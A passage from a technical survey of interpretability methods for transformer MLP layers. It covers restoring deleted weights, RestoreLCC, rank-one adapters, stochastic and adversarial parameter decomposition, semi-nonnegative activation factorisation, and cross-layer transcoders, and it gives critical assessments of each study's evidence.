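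A reader of the project asked whether such a patch could restore dangerous knowledge that had been deliberately removed. This experiment doesn't show that it could, because the patch learned from the intact model's predictions. Someone with only the damaged model would need another source for the missing information.

### Which weights to train

The patch's success may have depended on training the whole row. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned an intact OLMo-1B on four-choice science questions, which it initially answered with 60.7% accuracy. Training only the top 4,096 positions in their ranking of super weights reduced accuracy to 26.3%, about chance level. Training 4,096 random positions in the same type of matrix raised it to 64.2%, and a rank-8 update to those matrices raised it to 68.8%.

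They conclude that a weight can be important without being trainable in isolation. The contrast is large, but the two successful controls used one random seed each. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights per model, so nearly all of the 4,096 positions can't be super weights in the original sense. All the runs used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for such sensitive weights.

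### RestoreLCC: compensating for pruned weights

People who compress a model by pruning, which sets many of its weights to zero, often train it afterwards to recover some of the lost performance. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a low-rank update to them. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, instead start from what pruning removed. Their method, RestoreLCC, has four steps:

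1. Run the original and pruned models on the same inputs, and record the difference in each attention head's output.
2. Apply an SVD to these differences to get directions v_i.
3. Use small classifiers to select the heads where adding the lost directions back seems most useful.
4. Train a strength β_i for each direction and an extra vector b, and add c = β_1 v_1 + β_2 v_2 + … + b to the head's output.

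Pruning half the weights of LLaMA-7B lowered its mean accuracy on seven tasks from 59.99% to 54.09%. RestoreLCC raised it to 58.83%, recovering 80% of the loss, compared with 37% for LoRA. Pruning also raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26, and RestoreLCC lowered it to 6.93, reversing only about a fifth of the increase.

RestoreLCC mostly compensates for the lost signal rather than restoring it. The vector c is the same for every input, so it can't restore the part of the signal that varied between inputs. The directions don't restrict c, because there are as many of them as the head's output has dimensions. They can combine to form any vector, so b adds nothing that they couldn't express. Removing the directions still lowered accuracy by 1.70 points and removing b lowered it by 0.57, but these drops must come from how training went or from noise, and the paper gives no error bars.

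The method can also make a pruned model more accurate than the original. After training on 100 examples from BoolQ, one pruned model scored 77.7% on the benchmark, while the original scored 75.0%. When Feng and colleagues projected some of the learned vectors onto the vocabulary, the top tokens included both "yes" and "no". Such vectors may help the model answer in the right format without helping it choose the right answer.

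Feng and colleagues say RestoreLCC extends to MLP layers, though they apply it to attention heads. The first two steps are the most useful for studying an MLP layer. One can give the intact and damaged versions the same input x and decompose the difference:

δ(x) = MLP_intact(x) − MLP_damaged(x)

Rank restoration can be applied to δ(x) itself by adding back its projection onto its first k directions for each token. This requires running the intact layer too, so we can use it to measure damage but not to compress the model. For the OLMo-1B deletion, δ(x) always lies along coordinate 1764, so one direction is enough for complete recovery. Recovering from the pruning of a whole layer would probably require many more, since MLP outputs vary in many directions.

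The order of the directions also matters here. In Feng and colleagues' tests on attention heads, some small directions helped the correct answer more than the largest one did, but only after the researchers multiplied the small ones by 1,000.

### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

A trained low-rank update can also add an ability. At rank one, LoRA trains two vectors, a and b, for each weight matrix. For an input x, it adds (a · x)b to the matrix's output, much like an extra neuron without a nonlinearity. The OLMo-1B patch has this form too, with b fixed at e_1764.

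Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained such adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They adapted all three MLP matrices and all four attention matrices in every layer, giving 192 MLP adapters and 256 attention adapters. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. Ward and colleagues compared the adapted model with one in which they fine-tuned every parameter, then switched off each type of adapter in turn.

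| Benchmark | Original | All adapters | Full fine-tuning | Recovery | MLP adapters only | Attention adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

The MLP adapters contributed more on both maths benchmarks, but the difference on GPQA is only one point. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so recovering 73% of the gap means recovering 8 problems out of 11. The adapters were trained together and may depend on one another, so the last two columns don't show what either type could achieve if trained alone.

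*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) made that comparison for a different purpose, which was to train models for safety while preserving their reasoning. Adapters in the MLP layers alone did about as well as adapters in both kinds of layer. Adapting only W_in also worked well, but adapting only W_out was noticeably worse.

Since a · x is one number per token, one can label an adapter like a neuron, by looking at the text where that number is largest. For example, one of Ward and colleagues' adapters activates on the word "Wait". A language model classified 22% of the adapters as having a single clear meaning, roughly the same as for ordinary MLP neurons. But steering the model along the adapters' directions took more than 50 times the normal activation to have a noticeable effect, and the results were inconclusive, so the labels only describe when an adapter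 is active.

The recovery fractions here compare the adapters with full fine-tuning, not with an undamaged model. Even 100% recovery would show only that the two kinds of training reach the same score, perhaps by different mechanisms. A small number of trained parameters also doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism. Subramanian and colleagues describe a method called TinyLoRA that succeeded on maths reasoning with only 13 trained numbers, which it spreads over the whole matrix using the original matrix's singular directions. An update built from the original directions is therefore not necessarily a restoration.

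### Telling restoration from compensation

The simplest check is to compare the repaired weights with the original ones, which would be identical if the restoration were exact. In OLMo-1B, the patched matrix differs from the original by a norm of at least 3.01 − 1.14 = 1.87, while the deletion changed it by at most 1.14. The repair moved the weights further from the original but brought the predictions closer. This rules out exact restoration, but different weights can still compute nearly the same function.

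The next check is to run the same tokens through the intact, damaged and patched models and compare the layer's output, then the outputs of later layers. For OLMo-1B, coordinate 1764 is the place to start. If its value in the patched model matches the intact model on the first token but not elsewhere, the patch has probably restored the super activation and little else. The damaged model is included because later layers sometimes compensate without any training. It also helps to ablate neuron 1710 in the intact and patched models. If this breaks only the intact model, the patched model no longer depends on the original neuron.

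However, copying activations between the models can give misleading results. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that patching usually replaces part of the residual stream and so overwrites information already there. One can instead swap a weight matrix between the models and recompute everything after it.

Finally, one should test the repair on inputs unlike the training data. The OLMo-1B patch was both trained and scored on Wikipedia text, so tests on code, dialogue and other languages would be informative. The best inputs are those on which neurons that usually fire together do not, as in the two-neuron example. If recovery falls sharply on such inputs, the patch has learned a substitute that works only where those neurons agree. The choice of score also matters, because a repair tested only on the four-choice science questions could look nearly complete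 while the model still couldn't write a sentence. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on those questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

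## Learning rank-one components of the weights

One can train rank-one components that sum to a model's existing weight matrix, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. A rank-one adapter instead adds a new component to the matrix.

Neurons and singular directions may not provide such pieces, since neurons can be polysemantic, and singular directions must be orthogonal and can't outnumber the matrix's dimensions. Suppose a matrix W maps five features into a plane, and its five columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon. W has rank two, so an SVD gives two pieces, each mixing at least four features. The two singular values are equal (√2.5), so the choice of directions is arbitrary. A more useful split would have five rank-one pieces, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere.

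Parameter decomposition tries to learn splits of this kind. It has three aims:

- **Faithfulness.** The pieces sum to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** The network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity.** Each piece has a low rank and spans few matrices.

The aims conflict. Keeping the whole network as a single piece is faithful and requires only one piece on any input, but that piece isn't simple. Splitting the network into individual weights makes each piece as simple as possible, but the network needs a great many of them at once.

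### From attributions to random removal

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each APD component has a value for every weight in the network. For each input, APD uses gradient attribution to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the k that matter most, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. A penalty also pushes the components towards low rank.

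APD has several practical problems, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set out to fix. A hundred components take up a hundred times the network's memory. The results depend heavily on k, which the researcher has to guess. Gradient attributions can also be badly wrong, as the toy model with cancelling effects showed. The new method, SPD, works as follows:

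1. Give each weight matrix C rank-one subcomponents, u_c v_cᵀ, where C can exceed the matrix's rank. Penalise the squared difference between their sum and the original matrix.
2. For each input, predict a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. A value of 1 means that the network needs the whole subcomponent, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. A tiny neural network makes each prediction from v_c · h, where h is the matrix's input.
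3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1, and multiply the subcomponent by the mask m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.
4. Run the network with the masked subcomponents as its weights, and penalise any change in its output. Because masking everything at once gives a noisy signal, do the same with one matrix masked at a time.
5. Penalise the sum of g_c^p over all subcomponents, where p is a positive constant.
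6. Update the subcomponents and the predictors together by gradient descent, and repeat.

The full loss is

L = L_sum + β_1 L_all + β_2 L_single + β_3 Σ g_c^p

L_sum comes from step 1, and L_all and L_single from step 4. Without the last term, the predictors could avoid all error by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1. That term penalises the importances, not the weights, so it avoids the shrinkage of subcomponents that was a problem in APD.

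The random masks matter when subcomponents cancel each other. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that always removes unneeded subcomponents together could label both as unneeded. With separate random masks, the logit changes by 3(r_1 − r_2), for an average squared error of 1.5, which training can reduce by raising their importances.

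### Tests on toy models

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on small networks in which they thought they knew most of the mechanisms. One was a trained version of the pentagon, which compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. SPD used five of its 20 available subcomponents, one for each column of W. Their directions matched the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were within 1% of the columns' lengths on average. APD's components were about 10% too short.

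The researchers then inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of this network. The network needs that matrix on almost every input, so a correct decomposition has two more subcomponents that are nearly always in use. SPD found these subcomponents, but APD didn't.

A third network, more relevant to MLP layers, has 50 ReLU neurons and learned to approximate x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, so each neuron has to help compute several functions. SPD split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one per function. Each subcomponent connected its input to many neurons, with almost the same weights as in the original network, so a list of neurons wouldn't have shown these subcomponents.

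The result for W_out is harder to judge. SPD returned 50 subcomponents that were always active together, which amounts to a single piece of rank 50. APD had returned about 100 pieces, roughly one per function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say they hadn't known which answer to expect. They now think APD's was wrong because of a poorly chosen k, and that SPD reconstructs the computation more cleanly. They may be right, but because they formed this view after seeing the results, this part of the test can't count as independent confirmation of SPD.

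SPD also recovered functions that were spread over two or three MLP layers, though these results varied with the random seed. When the coefficient β_3 was too low, several subcomponents were active for the same function, and when it was too high, importances fell well below 1 and W_out split into about one piece per function, much as it had under APD. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that this false splitting largely disappears if masks can't go below zero. SPD's implementation had allowed negative masks.

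### Why unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

Work led by Christensen in 2025 was the first to apply SPD to a pretrained language model, but only to a single layer of GPT-2-small. According to the 2026 paper, no one applying SPD had measured how well the output is preserved under the worst choice of masks, so it's hard to say how faithful those subcomponents were.

Random masks mostly test typical removals. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, an optimiser could find masks that made the output worse than random. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a loss for masks that gradient ascent chooses to do the most damage. The search can change only the part of each subcomponent that is removable according to its importance.

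| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Weights for the whole network | Rank-one piece of one matrix | Rank-one piece of one matrix |
| How it finds what an input needs | Gradient attribution, top k | A tiny predictor per piece | One transformer that reads all activations |
| Removal during training | All but the top k | Random and partial | Random and worst-case, both partial |
| Pressure towards simplicity | Penalty on rank | Rank fixed at one | Rank fixed at one, penalty on frequent use |

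VPD also keeps the difference between each matrix and the sum of its subcomponents as a separate remainder, which training is meant to make small and unnecessary.

The penalty on frequent use exists because even a rank-one subcomponent can take part in two unrelated computations. In some decompositions, a subcomponent took part in one when v_c · h was strongly positive and in the other when it was strongly negative. The penalty grows roughly as s · log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of tokens in a batch on which the network needs the subcomponent. One subcomponent needed on 8 tokens gets a penalty of 25.4, while two needed on 4 tokens each get a total of 18.6, so the penalty favors splitting.

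A thought experiment in the VPD paper shows why it isn't enough to remove all the unneeded components at once. In it, a decomposition has one component for each training input, with weights chosen so that the component produces the right output for that input by itself. Each component has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. This decomposition reproduces every training output with one component at a time, but it is only a lookup table and explains nothing about the network. It fails as soon as some of the other components are partly switched on, because they interfere.

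Under the stricter condition, explanations from different inputs can also be combined. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the union of the two sets should explain the output on both.

However, we shouldn't demand this for every combination. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to a logit, at random. Their total is typically about 0.1 in size. Removing only the negative ones would leave a total of about 5, although no single subcomponent matters. To stop the search from exploiting such noise, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate VPD with one set of r values for a whole batch of text, so that only systematic faults do much damage. They don't know exactly how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology,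 and requiring the decomposition to be robust to those.

### A 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and used VPD to decompose all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. The MLP layers are plain GELU layers with the same widths as GPT-2-small's. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were active on each token. An SVD of the same matrices would give up to 18,432 pieces, so VPD used fewer even though more were available.

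| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached each loss. For example, it reached a loss of 2.95 after 11.3% of its training.

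The last three rows and the "All" row, read from the bottom up, form a kind of restoration curve. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 reduces the loss by 0.08. Switching on all the other components, which VPD classes as unnecessary on those tokens, reduces it by another 0.22. If these components were really unnecessary, restoring them should make no difference. Each may matter very little, but together they account for nearly all of the remaining gap.

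Bushnaq and colleagues accept that importance is a matter of degree. They suggest training a predictor to rank subcomponents, so that a user could choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one. They also note that training directly for the threshold rows would make those losses almost perfect without making the decomposition more faithful, since a lookup table would also score well.

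The worst-case tests are less encouraging. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.83. It rises to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Setting every matrix to zero gives 67.2. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is achievable, though they don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above.

Other tests went better. When they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that VPD doesn't simply divide the network as finely as it can. They also showed a language model several text examples on which a subcomponent was important, plus one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as conventionally trained transcoders on this test once they ignored importances below 0.1. It also reached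 a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but not when both methods had the same training objective.

### What the MLP subcomponents do

Some MLP subcomponents have narrow, testable roles. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 54.7%. Two W_out subcomponents, one in each of the last two layers, contribute most directly to this prediction. Removing one lowers the probability to 15.8%, removing the other to 24.3%, and removing both to 4.6%. With both removed, the model favours other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so the two subcomponents seem to help select the kind of bracket.

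Learned subcomponents can still be polysemantic. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%. A pair of subcomponents in the first MLP layer responds to "princess", and attention carries the result forward. One of the pair is active on female names and text about women, but also in scientific contexts that seem unrelated.

This example also shows how much a circuit depends on how one tests it. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her" when everything else is switched off. They found six, which raised the probability to 89.5%. The same six also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But when an optimiser could choose a mask, which sets how much of each other subcomponent to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search that accounted for such masks kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst masks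 tested still lowered the probability to 44.3%.

The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they leave out whatever the intact model does about competing predictions. The VPD paper warns that this problem probably affects most work that finds circuits by masking. This seems true of the learned masks and sparse neuron circuits described earlier, though those methods used different replacement values and nobody in that work ran this test on them.

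Bushnaq and colleagues also used a subcomponent to edit the model. In a single W_out matrix, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write vector of one with a multiple of the direction for the token "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

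For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA updates of the same matrix to make the same change as their manual edit. An update trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. An update trained on 947 examples did better on both. They call the edit preliminary and say they deliberately picked a behaviour with a few dedicated subcomponents. They think such edits may be useful where labelled examples are scarce.

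The comparison is also weak because the chosen subcomponent defined the task. They took the LoRA training examples from places where the subcomponent was important, and measured success only where it was active. An emoticon that it missed wouldn't have counted against the edit. Independently labelled emoticons would be a better test.

### Are these the network's own mechanisms?

In the 2025 paper, this is partly true by definition, since Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey call any components that meet the three aims the network's mechanisms. The 2026 paper more cautiously calls such components strong candidates for the mechanisms, provided one accepts that networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

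The best argument for VPD is that it keeps the original architecture. Any combination of subcomponents is a set of weights the network could have had, whereas a trained substitute for a layer may compute things in a way the layer can't. But this doesn't make the split unique. In the toy network, the 50 subcomponents of W_out had no preferred directions and only their sum was meaningful, so it would have been a mistake to interpret any one of them as a mechanism.

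Grouping subcomponents is supposed to solve this problem. In the toy models, the researchers could see which ones belonged together. VPD adds an algorithm that merges subcomponents if doing so gives a shorter description of which ones are in use. The algorithm only considers whether subcomponents are important on the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully, and rarely used it in their analyses because single subcomponents were usually readable already. That is a reasonable way to explore a model, but a subcomponent can be readable without being complete. Because grouping happens after training, training also tests the parts of a larger mechanism separately, which may be stricter than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes problems in practice.

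The nonlinearity in MLP layers is another gap, because the effects of W_in subcomponents don't simply add up. The paper's circuit diagrams summarise each interaction between subcomponents as a single number for one prompt, so they can't predict what the layer would do on another prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't yet explain the computation. Their early analysis suggests that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, but they describe the analysis as far from definitive.

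They also claim that working with weights avoids having to choose a baseline for activations. This is only partly true, because removing a subcomponent still sets its output to zero. One attention subcomponent behaves almost like a constant, and removing it nearly destroys the bracket prediction, probably because later layers depend on the usual size of the residual stream.

The results also depend on the settings and take a lot of computation to produce. Two learning rates and the coefficient on the importance penalty usually need the most tuning. If the coefficient is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it's too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. The authors say they aren't confident their losses are the best ones.

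VPD's importance predictor is an eight-layer transformer. Based on its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. The decomposition ran on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. By a rough estimate, training the predictor alone took twice as much computation as training the model, not counting the repeated runs with masked weights.

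Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey argue that any method of predicting importance is acceptable in principle, even one that uses a much larger network to explain a small one. Their argument is sound as long as removing the pieces confirms the predictions, so the weak results against stronger searches matter more.

The compute required also makes it uncertain how far the method will scale. Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model in the VPD paper, and frontier models are larger still. None of the results above show that a model that large would split into readable pieces, or that the search for harmful masks would remain feasible. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that better searches and predictors will help. They also suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts, which would recover only the subcomponents relevant to those texts but might take much less compute. This may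 be the most practical version for someone studying one behaviour in one MLP layer.

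## Replacing the layer or grouping its neurons

When single neurons are hard to interpret, researchers can look for groups of neurons that act together, or train a substitute layer with clearer parts to imitate the original. Grouping leaves the model unchanged, so researchers can test any claim about a group on the original neurons. A substitute layer can have far more parts, but findings about it apply to the original only if the two compute their outputs in similar ways.

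### Factorising the activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, find groups by running the model on n tokens and collecting the hidden activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) then approximates A by a product of two smaller matrices:

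A ≈ ZY

Z has d_mlp rows and k columns. Each column defines a group by giving every neuron a weight. Y has k rows and n columns, and each column lists how much of each group is present on one token. The entries of Z can have either sign, but those of Y can't be negative.

Constraining Y to be nonnegative makes each token's activations a sum of groups, with none subtracted. Without this constraint, a truncated SVD would give the best fit, but infinitely many other factorisations would fit equally well, since ZY equals (ZR)(R⁻¹Y) for any invertible matrix R. The constraint rules out most of these alternatives. In work on images, similar constraints have produced recognisable parts such as eyes and noses. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation constrains both matrices, so it cannot reproduce negative activations, which can be slight in GELU neurons and strong in gated neurons.

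The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternates between two updates that reduce the squared error. One solves for the best Z given Y, and the other multiplies each entry of Y by a nonnegative factor, which keeps Y nonnegative. To keep the groups small, it also zeroes all but the largest few percent of the weights in each column of Z.

A group z_i becomes a direction in the residual stream when W_out multiplies it:

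f_i = W_out · z_i

For example, the three neurons in the earlier toy layer have write vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), so two groups with weights (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) write along (4, 1) and (1, 0). If a token has coefficients 1 and 2 on these groups, its neuron activations are (2, 3, −2) and the layer's output is (4, 1) + 2 · (1, 0) = (6, 1). The second neuron would look polysemantic by itself because it belongs to both groups.

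Unlike the exact toy factorisation, a real one leaves an error of W_out(A − ZY) in the output. With k groups, the reconstructed outputs span at most k directions. Shafran and colleagues used 100 to 400 groups, far fewer than the roughly 3,900 directions that Wang and colleagues had to restore in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A few hundred groups may therefore describe some of what a layer does, but they can't replace the layer.

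### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

A group is easy to label because its row of Y shows which tokens use it most. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, one group had its largest coefficients on forms of "resonate".

Shafran and colleagues tested such labels by having GPT-4o-mini describe each group from its top contexts, then write five sentences expressing the described concept and five neutral ones. For each sentence they took the highest cosine similarity between the group and the activations on any token. The score is

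log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences)

More than 75% of the groups had a positive score. This is weak evidence, because averages of 0.30 and 0.29 would give a positive score, and a group with a meaningless label should get one about half the time. The comparison with SAEs is more informative. SNMF did about as well as or better than public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same activations. But these small SAEs may have been a weak baseline, since many of their features never activated on Gemma-2-2B. Shafran and colleagues think more tuning could make them competitive.

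The steering test amplified one feature while the model continued the prompt "I think that". It used seven strengths, each chosen to reach a set KL divergence from the normal predictions, and both signs of the feature. Eight continuations were sampled for each combination, 112 in total. GPT-4o-mini graded how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the best result was kept for each feature. Setting the KL divergence is a useful control because otherwise a method could do better just by changing the output more.

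SNMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average representation of neutral sentences from the average for sentences about a chosen concept. In early layers, steered text expressed the concept well but was often less fluent.

In later layers, a high score is weaker evidence that the model itself uses the concept. Each feature there was described from the tokens whose logits its direction raises or lowers most, so steering along that direction is almost guaranteed to make the described tokens more likely. This applies to every method, so it doesn't explain SNMF's lead. The groups may also depend on the random starting matrices, since the algorithm can reach different solutions, and Shafran and colleagues didn't compare starting points rigorously.

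### Days of the week

Groups can share neurons, and Shafran and colleagues used this to look for a hierarchy. They factorised GPT-2 Small's activations on sentences about units of time, then factorised the resulting groups with a smaller k, and repeated this. Groups for single days merged into groups for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days in general. All seven days shared a core of strongly weighted neurons, but Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the working days.

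They then tested the idea in GPT-2 Large, again with the prompt "I think that". They amplified either the neurons shared by all seven groups or those exclusive to one day, and recorded the change in the logit for each day's name.

| Neurons amplified | Change for own day | Change for other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
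| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

The pattern holds for all but two of the 42 effects on other days. Tuesday's increase is small but still exceeds the change for every other day by at least 2.7. This supports the idea that the model combines a general "day" group with smaller groups that pick out the specific day. The evidence for the shared core would be stronger if the effect on unrelated words were shown alongside it, since a large enough disturbance could raise many logits at once. The prompt is also unrelated to weekdays, so the test shows what these neurons can do when amplified, but not how much the model relies on them to name a day in ordinary text.

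### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide substitute for an MLP layer with few active units on any one token:

T(x) = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + b

Here z_j is the activation of feature j, d_j is its write vector, and b is a constant vector. A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from its input x, so its features describe a step from input to output, and researchers can trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. An SAE trained on the layer's output doesn't show how the layer computed that output.

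A common training loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ · Σ_j z_j ‖d_j‖

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages activating many features. The penalty includes the length of d_j because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen the write vectors to compensate.

This penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, so the transcoder's output is systematically too small. If the correct output is one unit along a single feature's direction, the loss at activation z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. Many researchers instead keep only the K largest activations on each token (TopK), which needs no penalty.

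Either way, training leaves an error on each token, e(x) = MLP(x) − T(x). A full replacement model uses the transcoders' outputs in every layer and lets the errors accumulate. A local replacement model adds back each e(x) computed on a given prompt, so it matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but part of its computation is unexplained. Attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features behind a prediction, show these errors as separate nodes. If much of the effect on a logit passes through error nodes, the features explain little of the prediction, even if they are readable.

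Similar features often appear in several layers, which makes attribution graphs large and repetitive. To reduce this repetition, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model, training the features for all layers together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate write vector for that layer and each later one, so a single feature can represent something the model builds up over several layers.

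### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

The extra write vectors also make it possible to predict a later layer's output without representing the computation that produced it. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the report of a one-week project, demonstrates this on a two-layer network built by hand. From four inputs of +1 or −1, the network computes

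(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer checks that both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but never activated a second-layer feature. Its eight working features were all in the first layer and formed a lookup table. Four of them each matched one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. In the real network, the second layer needs the first layer's results to compute the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed the outputs, but each writes only to its own layer, so first-layer features can't write the answer into the second layer's output.

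The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Under TopK, an active feature can write to later layers with no added penalty. The penalty above usually uses the length of all the feature's write vectors joined into one. A feature with an activation of 1 that writes a unit vector to each of two layers therefore has a penalty of √2 (about 1.41), while two separate features would have a total penalty of 2. Over 12 layers, the penalties are about 3.5 and 12.

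A reader suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1, where a lookup table should fail. The researchers liked the idea, but pointed out that two different circuits can also agree on every input. The difference between such circuits may not matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but it does matter to someone asking whether a model computed an intermediate result.

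The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers, while the single-layer transcoders' contributions were spread evenly across the model's layers. But different teams trained the two sets of Gemma transcoders, so other training differences may have contributed. The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled, but it shows only where the features are, not whether any real step is missing.

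### The greater-than task in GPT-2

The interpretability company Goodfire tested a cross-layer transcoder on a task for which researchers had already worked out part of the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 11. Those researchers had found MLP neurons that together raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

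The transcoder in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* has 49,152 features in each of 12 layers (589,824 in total), and training used 100 million tokens. It averaged 79 active features and reached a token accuracy of 59%. If token accuracy means how often the replacement model's top prediction matches GPT-2's, the two models disagree on about two in five tokens.

The researchers built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features contributing most to each of the top 10 logits. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated each feature's direct effect on every possible answer by adding up its write vectors for all later layers.

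Some of the features fit the task well. One in layer 8 usually activates on later years in passages full of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. Others were more surprising:

- The layer 8 feature favours answers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 after 90.
- Another feature contributes only for starting years from 6 to 14, and favours answers between about 10 and 30. A third contributes only when the year is 11.
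- One influential feature does the opposite of the task, promoting small numbers when the starting year is below 27.
- A feature that promotes even answers after odd years also activates before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites.

Goodfire concludes that the results confirm the method can find interesting structure semi-automatically, but notes that the features look less clean than the original neurons. This conclusion seems fair for finding relevant features, but the study only partly replicates the mechanism. A feature that favours large numbers whatever the starting year can't compare years by itself, and features limited to a few starting years look more like entries in a lookup table. They may reflect how GPT-2 works, or how a sparse substitute approximates it.

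The choice of prompt could explain part of the difference. When the starting year is 1711, any feature that favours large numbers helps, because most two-digit numbers are above 11. Selecting features over many starting years, as the original analysis did, might have given a cleaner set. The heatmaps show only direct effects, and they sometimes did not match the text on which a feature was most active. Goodfire suggests that interactions between features may be responsible. Removing the selected features and checking whether the model still prefers later years would test their role more directly.

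### Mixture of Decoders

A transcoder with K active features must build its output from K write vectors and a constant. With K = 32 in a model with 3,072 dimensions, that is a severe restriction. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, propose a substitute called a Mixture of Decoders (MxD), which switches whole sublayers on and off:

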